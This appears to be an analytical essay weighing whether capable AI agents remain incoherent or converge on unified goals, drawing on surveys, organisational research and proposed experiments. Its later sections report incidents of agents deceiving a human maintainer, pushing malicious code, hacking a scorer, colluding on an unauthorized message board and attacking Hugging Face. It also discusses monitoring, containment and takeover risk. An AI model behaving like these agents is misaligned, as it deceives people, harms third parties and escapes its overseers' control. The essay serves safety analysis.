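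Raters may also have mistaken simplicity for coherence. Another commenter imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is thirsty, but it seems more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe. A rat that learned to use the lever would be more goal-directed than the tree in the sense that matters for AI risk, because it would be pursuing water where the tree can't.

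The result for organizations could come from how people choose examples. Suppose half of all firms are clever and half are well run, and the two traits are unrelated. Out of 100 firms, 25 are both, 25 are only clever, 25 are only well run and 25 are neither. If firms become well known only by being clever, well run or both, a list of well-known firms leaves out the last 25. On that list, half the clever firms are well run, while all the firms that aren't clever are. Clever firms therefore look worse run than others, although the two traits are unrelated across all firms.

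The rankings of AI models are the hardest to interpret. According to a commenter who went through the data, only two of the five raters considered GPT-3 more intelligent than an oak tree. The list also included ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and it is unclear what would count as a goal for it. All the models predate the first popular language-model agents.

The same commenter thought the pattern looked weak among humans alone, where there is no need to rank people against plants and software. But the person who chose the humans was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid, so the list included only people of about median intelligence or higher. A narrow range can hide a real correlation, so the weak pattern isn't strong evidence against the theory.

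The three phrasings of the coherence question add to the confusion. In the 2026 discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a commenter argues that the first two suggest an entity that wants something specific and well defined, while the third is about parts that work against each other. A doctor who also raises children and plays the cello has no single goal, but she doesn't necessarily undermine herself. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution does undermine himself, even if the resolution serves his only goal. Raters could therefore rank the doctor low on coherence if they thought mainly of simple goals, or high if they thought of self-sabotage.

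When Hägele and colleagues reprinted the survey, they inverted the coherence ranks and labelled them "error-incoherence". But the survey did not measure how errors vary, so it can't confirm their experiments, even though its trend is in the same direction as the trend in one of them.

Gwern, a writer who often comments on AI, objects to the conclusion Sohl-Dickstein draws from the ranking. A person may be far less coherent than an amoeba and still kill amoebas by pouring bleach down a drain. The survey didn't measure how much power an entity has over others, so its ranking can't show which entities are safe to live beside. The next section covers whether incoherence makes an AI system safer.

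Given these objections, the survey is very weak evidence that intelligence reduces coherence, and better evidence that even researchers use the word "coherence" loosely.

### Relative and absolute coherence

One commenter in the 2026 discussion accepts most of the raters' judgments but denies that they are reassuring. For example, the commenter says Google is less coherent but more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, and explains how both can be true by distinguishing "relative coherence" from "absolute coherence".

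Relative coherence compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used the same parts slightly differently. It is low when two departments build the same tool, or when one department needs information that another has and doesn't share. Absolute coherence is how much the system can bring together for one task. With invented numbers, a start-up and a large firm might compare as follows:

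| | Start-up | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 100,000 |
| Share of the staff's potential that the firm uses | 90% | 40% |
| Useful work in a year | 9 person-years | 40,000 person-years |
| Useful work on the largest single project | 9 person-years | 800 person-years |

The large firm wastes more than half of its staff's potential and puts only 2 per cent of its useful work into its largest project, but that project is still almost 90 times as large as everything the start-up does.

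Growth tends to lower relative coherence because a system with more parts has more ways to arrange them badly. The commenter says an infant has perhaps five actions and uses them well to get food and sleep, while an adult misses opportunities everywhere. This resembles Sohl-Dickstein's argument from constraint, but it doesn't imply that the adult is worse at any particular task.

A capable system may have good reason to stay disorganized. Another commenter notes that effort spent on becoming more coherent is not available for anything else. If the large firm spent a tenth of its staff's time on coordination, it would get more done only if the remaining nine tenths used more than 44 per cent of their potential, up from 40 per cent now.

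For agents, METR's time horizons come closer to measuring absolute coherence, since they track how long a task an agent can complete. Relative coherence is harder to measure because it requires knowing what the same model could have done with its steps better arranged. Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day project offered one glimpse of this, when closer direction of the worker agents made a training job several times faster. For organizations, Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring the share of a scarce resource, such as staff time, that goes to activities not directly linked to the mission. A researcher could try the same with an agent's tokens, but would have to decide which ones are directly linked to the task. Sohl-Dickstein raises a similar problem for organizations when he asks how to classify time spent on fundraising.

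### Inconsistent choices and judgments

Psychologists have found that individual people are inconsistent in ways that resemble the refund agent's failings. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky had students choose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The students saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel. The shading looked almost the same for neighbouring gambles, so many students chose the larger prize. The difference was obvious between the first gamble and the last, so they chose the better chance, which made their preferences circular.

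Tversky chose the eight students in his main experiment because an earlier session suggested that they tended to have cyclic preferences. His result therefore shows that people can have such preferences, but not how often they do. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober found that nearly all their participants' choices fitted rankings that were each consistent but changed from one moment to the next. Mazeika and colleagues' fitted scores for language models leave the same ambiguity, because a model's single answers can form a cycle even if it has a stable tendency over many answers.

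Experts also disagree with each other and with themselves. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, describe a test at an insurance company where several underwriters independently priced the same cases. Executives had expected two underwriters to differ by around 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent of the pair's average. At that difference, one underwriter might charge a customer $725 and another $1,275. The book also cites a study in which software developers estimated, on two separate days, how long the same task would take. Each developer's two estimates differed by 71 per cent on average.

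*Noise* divides squared error into bias and unwanted variation, as Hägele and colleagues do for language models. By that standard, much professional error is incoherent. Insurance companies still make money, partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other in the company's total, although this doesn't help a customer who paid too much.

### Conflict inside organizations

A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members has a clear ranking. Suppose three managers vote on what the store should offer Mei Davis:

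| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Refund | Credit | Replacement |
| Finance | Credit | Replacement | Refund |
| Warehouse | Replacement | Refund | Credit |

The sales and warehouse managers outvote the finance manager to rank a refund above credit. Sales and finance rank credit above a replacement, and finance and the warehouse rank a replacement above a refund. The store's preferences form the same cycle as the refund agent's, although no individual manager's do.

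Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem in general. Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The group must prefer X to Y whenever every member does, its choice between X and Y must depend only on how members rank those two, and no single member's ranking may always prevail. Groups can still rank options consistently when their members agree enough, as they often do. A firm can also drop the last condition and let one manager decide, which is one way hierarchy makes organizations more coherent.

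Even firms with a chief executive seldom pursue one goal. Cyert and March (1963), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, describe a business as a coalition of groups that want different things. The business rarely resolves their conflicts, and instead attends to different goals at different times. A store might make refunds more generous after a wave of complaints and then tighten them after a poor quarter. No single, simple goal predicts both decisions, but the store can stay in business for decades.

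### How inconsistent people finish long projects

Organizations have several ways to make it less important for each person to stay consistent. One is dividing work. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explained its value with a story about two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when the maker puts it down to answer the phone. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch.

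If both makers have the same 1 per cent chance of interruption at every part, Tempus finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts, and he places about 2.3 million parts on average to finish one. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but he loses at most one small unit when he is interrupted, so he finishes after placing about 1,200 pieces on average. Meyerson and colleagues' system for the Towers of Hanoi gains from small steps in a similar way, though it corrects errors by voting. In both cases, someone had to know beforehand where the work could be split.

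Deadlines help people who put things off. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 people to proofread three texts. Those given evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came second, and those given only a final deadline found the fewest. People evidently knew they needed deadlines but didn't set them as well as the researchers did.

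Written records preserve a decision after the people who made it have left or forgotten their reasons. A builder who works from drawings can't easily move the staircase halfway through construction without somebody noticing. Harnesses that store an agent's plan in files serve a similar purpose.

These supports make it hard to say how coherent people are on their own. In Hamilton's fit to METR's data, the hazard of failure fell faster over a task for people than for agents, though differences in ability between people could explain this. A person who designs a bridge over five years has colleagues, inspectors and a contract. We should compare the coherence of her finished project with that of an agent's work in its harness, and compare an agent without its harness with a person who has no notes or colleagues.

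### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

Humans and firms are good evidence that a system can be very capable without having a single purpose. The strongest form of the closing-gap view holds that very capable agents must end up with one fixed goal, so its defenders need to explain why AI would differ from every capable system so far. The comparison is also evidence against inferring that an agent can't finish long and difficult projects because it is inconsistent.

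The comparison is a poorer guide to whether agents will stay as inconsistent as they are now, because developers can copy a model and nobody can copy a person. Two underwriters disagree partly because they have different experience and temperaments, but two copies of a model with the same prompt start out identical and can differ only through sampling and rounding. An organization made of copies might therefore avoid some of the conflict that Cyert and March describe. Giving the copies different roles could bring the conflict back, since a model's ranking of outcomes changes a great deal with the character it plays. Copies also share their mistakes. If the model misreads the returns policy, every copy may refuse Davis's refund, whereas at least one human clerk might have read the policy correctly.

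Outcomes also shape models in training far more directly than they shaped people. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that living creatures seem more coherent than AI models because evolution keeps extra intelligence only when it helps the creature survive and reproduce. He adds that evolution doesn't necessarily select for coherence, and gives the peacock's tail as an example of a trait that can spread while harming the species. A developer can run one refund case a thousand times and reinforce the attempts that worked, but a store can't rerun a quarter. Training therefore has a much better chance of removing inconsistency, though only in behaviour that someone scores.

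Models are easy to rerun, which helps after training too. A person who gives a second opinion usually remembers the first, but a fresh run of a model has no access to the earlier one, so a store can compare several independent attempts before it acts. Between sessions, this lack of memory is a disadvantage. A clerk who promised Davis a refund yesterday will probably remember it and would be embarrassed to deny it, while an agent depends on a written record of the promise.

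One commenter on the 2023 essay expects an artificial superintelligence to be easier to make coherent than a human, because people engineer it, whereas hormones constantly adjust human motivation. The commenter underrates the difficulty, since developers don't design a model's weights one by one and can't yet work out most of what the weights do. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that people may use their intelligence to become more coherent when they form organizations with a mission, and that sufficiently intelligent AI systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent too. Agents that write notes and instructions for later sessions already have some of the means to do this.

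## Whether incoherent but capable agents are dangerous

People and firms without a single purpose still cause disasters, but mostly by accident. Those who find incoherence reassuring expect the same of AI agents. They argue that an agent would have to pursue the same goal through a great many steps to take power from people who resist, and to keep it. An agent whose aims vary would keep abandoning or undoing its own work. It could still wreck a database or a power station, but people would notice the damage, find the cause and fix it.

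Arithmetic partly supports the argument that incoherent agents' errors cancel out. Suppose 10,000 runs of an agent each push some outcome one unit up or one unit down. If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel out, and the typical net effect is about 100 units (the square root of 10,000). If every run pushes the same way, the net effect is 10,000 units. But even a slight common tendency makes the net effect much larger than in the random case. If 55 per cent of the runs push up and 45 per cent push down, it is about 1,000 units. The argument therefore holds only if the agents' errors have almost nothing in common and can offset each other. An underpaid refund can offset an overpaid one, but no other error can make up for a deleted database.

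### Influence and persistence

In his notes on Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay, Jakub Kraus asks readers to imagine giving the US Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wants. The essay's survey raters judged Congress one of the least coherent organizations, but Kraus expects it would still pursue intermediate goals effectively. He favours asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

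This is a good reply about harm, but it assumes that the incoherent system already has power, whereas the reassuring argument is about whether such a system could acquire it. The reply is stronger where people hand over influence, as a store does when it lets an agent make payments.

An agent whose behaviour varies between runs can still be persistent within a single run, and a single run can do a lot of damage. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, gave seven models a difficult cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented identities to pressure a human maintainer of the project, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the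 code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

Most runs of the same model on the same challenge contained no such behaviour, but in this run the agent kept working toward one goal through several setbacks. Inconsistency across runs is therefore a poor guide to how persistently an agent will pursue a goal within a single run.

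### How a rare act becomes likely

AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over ten of the runs. If each run has a probability p of containing such an action, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such run in n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a p of 10/122, this comes to 82 per cent for 20 runs and 99 per cent for 50. The rate differed widely between models:

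| | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance of at least one in 20 runs | Chance of at least one in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 82% | 99% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 44% | 77% |

The other five models had no such runs in 44 attempts.

These rates don't apply to the products that companies sell. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and deliberately given the agents internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

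The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Such links make misbehaviour cluster. In an extreme case, runs might come in batches of ten that either all misbehave or all behave. The chance of at least one bad run in 20 would be only 16 per cent at the same average rate, but each bad batch would contain ten bad runs.

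Even a much lower rate would matter for a widely used agent. If the rate were a hundred times lower than AISI's, and the runs were independent, about 5,600 runs would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one bad run. A popular product could reach that number quickly.

But a single bad run does not amount to a bid for power. If a plan needed five particular runs to misbehave, and the runs were independent, the chance that all five would do so at AISI's rate would be about one in 270,000. They would also have to be working toward the same goal. This reassuring argument is strong as long as each run starts afresh, but much weaker when agents can leave things for one another, as they did in AISI's test.

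### Goals that come from elsewhere

AISI concludes that the Mythos 5 agent was trying to solve the challenge it had been given, and that deception emerged as a by-product. The agent wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

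An agent can pursue a goal from its prompt as steadily as one of its own. The best models of 2026 mostly keep to such a goal even when people in a simulation argue against it, and a malicious user could supply a harmful goal just as easily. But a prompt affects only the runs that use it, whereas an incentive from training affects every copy of the model and so could push their errors in the same direction, which would stop them from cancelling out.

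### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

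Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, most of the agents joined the attack to learn how to fool an automated scorer. They had already found a general way to produce answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The investigator says she had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

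The evidence for that motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating.

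OpenAI traces this conduct partly to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. The company found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program got access to the original and submitted a copy, and training rewarded it. OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the attack for persistence and for collaboration between agents, according to the company's report as quoted by CyberScoop.

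### Accident, incentive or both

Much of the set-up was accidental. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share of them used the message board.

The agents' response was much less random. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many had noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that hacking other companies' systems was out of scope, but went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents only occasionally held back on ethical grounds, such as when one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher.

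These agents read each other's messages, so they aren't hundreds of independent cases, but unrelated errors would not have led hundreds of agents to seek the same information. Their conduct looks like both an accident and the pursuit of a trained-in incentive, because mistakes in the set-up gave them a reason and an opportunity to cheat, and training had rewarded cheating.

The link with persistence also complicates Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more varied in longer attempts. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Hägele and colleagues could still be right about wrong answers, because a longer attempt gives an agent more ways to get a question wrong. But it also gives the agent more time to look for a workaround, and many agents may find the same one.

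The message board let work continue after individual runs had ended. One agent near the end of its run gave its research to a new agent with the same task, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. The group was disorderly. Agents overwrote each other's files, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step before going ahead. Wijk and colleagues still believe that the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. The agents didn't need a shared memory or a stable purpose of their own because the messages contained the plan.

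### No sign of a lasting purpose

Someone who finds incoherence reassuring can reply that neither incident was a bid for power and that both lasted only days. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm from them. At OpenAI, activity dropped sharply after many of the leading agents stopped running, probably for reasons outside their control. A main coordinator had already stopped focusing on Hugging Face after other agents found no link to the test.

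The agents didn't seem attached to their own survival either. Several volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and some of those runs did end early. Wijk and colleagues also found very little reasoning about how to hide from people, as opposed to hiding from the scorer. These findings are more consistent with agents trying to pass a test than with agents planning to gain lasting power.

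The agents' willingness to end a run is less reassuring than it seems, because a group can outlast members who don't protect themselves, as an ant colony does when its workers readily die for it. The evidence is also limited, because the investigators covered events only up to 13 July and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

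The incidents are harder to reconcile with the claim that people will notice accidents and repair the cause. People noticed the warning signs, but their repairs didn't remove the agents' reason to cheat. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and they decided the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. On 19 July, OpenAI detected the activity behind the attack, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in.

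AISI's controls worked faster, but AISI says that in several cases human vigilance alone narrowly prevented success.

Cotra thinks the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in a statement quoted by *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.

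Cotra's comparison is a personal judgement, and it is hard to know what the halfway point to a takeover would look like. The agents cooperated on a larger scale and more ambitiously than in earlier incidents, but neither investigation found an aim that lasted beyond the test. A commenter on her essay doubts that "rogue agency" is the right description, since hiding information and influencing the evaluator can be useful to any system that is trying very hard to complete a task. The commenter's account seems to fit what happened in July better. It is only mildly comforting, because agents with a longer task would have a reason to keep behaving this way for longer.

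### What to work on first

If unrelated accidents are the main danger, developers should limit what agents can reach and make their actions easy to reverse. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* expects failures of this kind and thinks the risk can be reduced with safety methods based on control theory, the study of how to keep systems within set limits. In line with this approach, AISI's response includes tightening internet access, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route.

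These measures also help against an agent that steadily pursues a wrong goal. A maintainer can refuse malicious code without knowing whether the agent that wrote it was confused or determined. Voting among several copies of a model, by contrast, would do little against an incentive that all the copies share.

Hägele and colleagues argue that capable AI systems may tend to fail erratically instead of steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If so, they say, research on reward hacking and badly specified goals gains importance relative to work that focuses mainly on aligning and constraining a perfect optimizer. RobertM objects that this argument relies on their disputed claim about model size. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their conclusion without that claim, because OpenAI found that training had rewarded the kind of conduct that later caused the harm.

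Better rewards will be hard to design. OpenAI says that finding a hidden shortcut is often what a capable agent should do, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. It also says that it can't easily ensure that every task in such large training runs has an intended solution.

The incident does not suggest that constraining agents has become less important, since agents that had learned to cheat also broke through the barriers around them. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. But developers remove some protections to measure what a model can do, so they need containment that works without those protections.

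The right response to a failure also depends on which of the two pictures is correct. After an isolated accident, a developer can repair the fault and carry on, as OpenAI did in early July. But if an incentive from training caused the failure, every copy of the model and every model derived from it is suspect. By the end of July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, along with its derivatives.

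## Predictions that would separate the two views

Most of the evidence that people cite fits both views, so it can't tell a developer whether the fault behind a failed run will go away with the next model. On both views, newer agents will be more accurate but will still fail on the hardest tasks of the day. Supporters of either view can also respond to a contrary result by moving their claim to other tasks. If an agent has become dependable at refunds but fails at fraud investigations, a sceptic can point to the investigations and an optimist to the refunds.

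In early 2026, Cotra reported that METR's pool had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Supporters of either view can cite these results, pointing to the 14 tasks the agent solved or to the ten it solved only sometimes.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) compares such debates to computational neuroscience, in which he finished a PhD in 2012. The field had many elaborate theories of the brain that contradicted one another, but experiments recorded too few neurons to refute any of them. He thinks that speculation about AI is in a similar state and that most of its ideas will turn out to be "silently wrong".

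### Forecasts that people have made

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus forecast in *Review of past predictions* that agents would be hyped throughout 2025 but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". Looking back on 2025 in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that agents had not been reliable and counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts as correct.

More optimistic forecasts for 2025 failed. Early that year, the chief executive of Salesforce said that agents would soon bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport reports that this didn't happen and describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. The investment firm Radical Ventures had expected web-browsing agents to be the next great success in consumer AI. It later said they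 had failed to catch on mainly because they were unreliable.

Marcus's forecast was right on most readings, but it can't separate the two views. Someone who expects the gap to close could also have agreed that agents would still be unreliable in 2025. Marcus also gave no success rate, and it is unclear whether his "very narrow use cases" include programming, where Newport accepts that agents did well.

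Cotra's forecasts are easier to score. On 14 January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she listed some tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and harder ones with about a 20 per cent chance. She scored them early, as of 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). These are the ones that bear most on long, unattended work:

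| Task | Chance given in January | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, with little help from the scaffold | 80% | Achieved |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from achieved |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. Cotra wrote that agents seemed to have every skill the party requires, yet nobody seemed to be using them this way. She expected their poor reliability and judgement to "really bite hard" for the wedding.

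Her forecast of METR's 50% time horizon was too low. In January, her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but by early March she thought the horizon would be more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise reports that agents had improved at programming faster than its forecasters expected over the previous three to five months.

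So far, people have tended to underestimate what agents can sometimes do and overestimate how soon they would be dependable enough for everyday work. Both views can explain this, since reliability could be catching up late or not catching up.

Other forecasts aren't due yet. The consultancy Forrester, in *Predictions 2026*, expects fewer than 15 per cent of firms to turn on the agent features in their automation software, but firms might leave them off because of cost or regulation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a more useful forecast. For the end of 2026, it predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

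A forecast without intermediate predictions is hard to test before its deadline. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6 per cent and criticizes Anthropic for making no intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a fixed set of tasks, so that neither side can switch to different ones. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks generate fresh versions of their tasks, for example by renaming fields or reordering data, which makes it harder for agents to look up the answers. The underlying job can still be the same for every model.

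The test also needs many runs of each task. METR uses six. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each run will pass all six more than half the time, and so look perfectly reliable. It would pass 20 out of 20 only about 12 per cent of the time.

Researchers should compare models at equal accuracy, because the consistency score changes with accuracy even if nothing else about the agent does. They also have to name a threshold before seeing the results. Sohl-Dickstein recommends registering hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, but he gives no numerical threshold for his own warning sign, which is that intelligence and coherence "start increasing together".

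The two views aren't exact opposites. If special training made agents coherent and larger size did not, both sides could claim to have been right, because the lasting-incoherence view is only that capability doesn't bring coherence *by itself*. Researchers testing the views should therefore record whether the newer model is larger, differently trained or in a better scaffold.

### Seven pairs of predictions

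Supporters of the lasting-incoherence view have made one broad prediction, that advanced AI systems will fail at complex tasks mostly in inconsistent ways (Hägele et al.). The predictions in this table are more specific inferences from the two views, and no supporter of either has stated them in this form.

| Measure | Derived from the lasting-incoherence view | Derived from the closing-gap view | Present reading |
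|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency at equal average accuracy | No higher in newer models | Higher by 0.2 or more | Not measured; nearly flat when accuracy differs |
| 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | Falls | Stays level or rises | About 0.2, no clear trend |
| Hazard shape k on equally hard tasks | Stays the same | Falls toward the human value of 0.37 | 0.6 to 0.9, but on tasks of mixed difficulty |
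| Prompt robustness on new rewordings | Stays below 0.95 on open-ended tasks | Reaches 0.95 or more | 0.91 for GPT-5.5 on GAIA |
| Goal drift under competing pressure | Returns when the pressure takes a new form | Stays near zero | Near zero under persuasion, common after another model's mistakes |
| Advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a simple one | Persists on tasks of a given length | Shrinks | No clean comparison between generations |
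| Link between preferences and quality of work | Stays near chance | Grows, but only on the strong form of the view | Near chance |

The closing-gap view's two predictions about horizons conflict. If success follows a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/k), so the ratio falls as k falls. At the human k of 0.37, it would be about 0.05. An agent whose k fell toward the human value would therefore support the view's prediction about k but count against its prediction about the ratio.

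Redwood Research's forecast has the same ambiguity. If the 50% horizon is five working years, or 10,000 hours, and the 90% horizon is 20 hours, a Weibull curve through those points has a shape parameter k of about 0.3. Someone could read this as very poor reliability or as an exceptional ability to stay on course once a task is under way.

The ratio is therefore the weakest test in the table. It would be better to track the 80% horizon itself, in hours, and to find k by recording when runs go wrong. Hamilton (2026), who found no link between a model's size and its k, suggests that developers may have to lower k through training. If they succeeded, that would support the closing-gap view on training but not on size.

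Comparing scaffolds would test the words "by itself" more directly. If newer models gained less than older ones from switching from a simple scaffold to an elaborate one, on tasks of the same length, more of the coherence would be coming from the models themselves. Researchers would have to tune both scaffolds equally carefully, or the comparison would mostly measure how much effort engineers had put into each.

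### An experiment with 8,000 runs

The most useful single experiment would compare two generations of a developer's models on the same 200 tasks, with each model running each task 20 times, for a total of 8,000 runs. METR's evaluations have about 1,000 runs and typically take at least one to two weeks, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible.

The researchers could design 20 kinds of task, such as repairing a database with linked faults or matching a store's refunds to its bank records. Each kind would come in ten sizes, which would take a skilled person from about 15 minutes to about three days. Both models would use the same simple scaffold, tools and limits. People would check every task for errors beforehand.

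Two models with the same success rate on a task get the same consistency score by definition, so comparing their scores on such tasks can't separate the two views. Their scores can differ when only their average accuracy is equal, as with the store's two refund agents, which each succeed 60 per cent of the time.

For each model, the researchers would therefore take four neighbouring task sizes on which its success rate averages about 60 per cent. Each model would get 80 tasks covering all 20 kinds of job, but the newer model's tasks would be larger. Its score would then measure how predictable it is at the limit of its ability, which the Princeton tests couldn't do. With 80 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the models would be at most about 0.08, so the experiment could detect a gain of 0.2.

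Researchers could also compare how consistently the two models plan, using individual tasks on which both have similar success rates. Successful runs tend to share steps because the task requires them, so without this matching, a model that succeeds more often would seem to plan more consistently for that reason alone. People would then list the subgoals in each run without knowing which model produced it.

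Suppose one run reproduces a fault, finds the faulty query, fixes it and tests the fix. Another reproduces the fault, finds the query and rebuilds the whole table. The two runs share two of five distinct subgoals, so their overlap is 40 per cent. Twenty runs give 190 pairs of runs for each task and model. The researchers would average the overlap over all matched tasks, because a success rate from 20 runs can easily be off by ten percentage points.

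Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents on long tasks may share assumptions with those used to evaluate them. If the developer rewarded the evaluation's subgoals during training, overlap could rise without any improvement in planning. The people who list the subgoals should therefore work independently of the developer.

The experiment would support the view that incoherence shrinks as models become more capable if the newer model's consistency score were at least 0.2 higher than the older model's at equal average accuracy, and its runs also shared clearly more subgoals on the matched tasks. It would support the view that incoherence lasts if the results ruled out a gain of 0.2 and the newer model's runs shared no more subgoals than the older model's. A null result with wide error margins would support neither view.

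Some results that would probably look like progress shouldn't count either. The newer model would almost certainly solve more of the 200 tasks, which alone might raise its consistency over the whole set. If its outcomes became more predictable but its subgoals didn't, it might have learned several good ways to do the same job. That result would show better cross-run consistency, but not whether the model plans any better.

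To find out whether size or training caused a gain, the researchers could add a smaller model from the newer generation, which would take 4,000 more runs. If the small model were as consistent as the large one at equal accuracy, size would be an unlikely explanation. They should also repeat the comparison with another developer's models, since one pair can't establish a trend.

Even this experiment would provide little evidence about very high reliability. At failure rates of around 0.01 per cent, Hamilton estimates that distinguishing his curve from METR's would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Failures that rare would still matter to a store that processes a million refunds a year.

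### Why tests of unified goals are scarce

Most of these measures concern how dependably an agent does assigned work. Even the drift tests measure whether an agent sticks to a goal given in the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't want. In the table, only the link between a model's preferences and its work is relevant to whether the model has a purpose of its own. People who expect agents only to become reliable needn't predict anything about that link.

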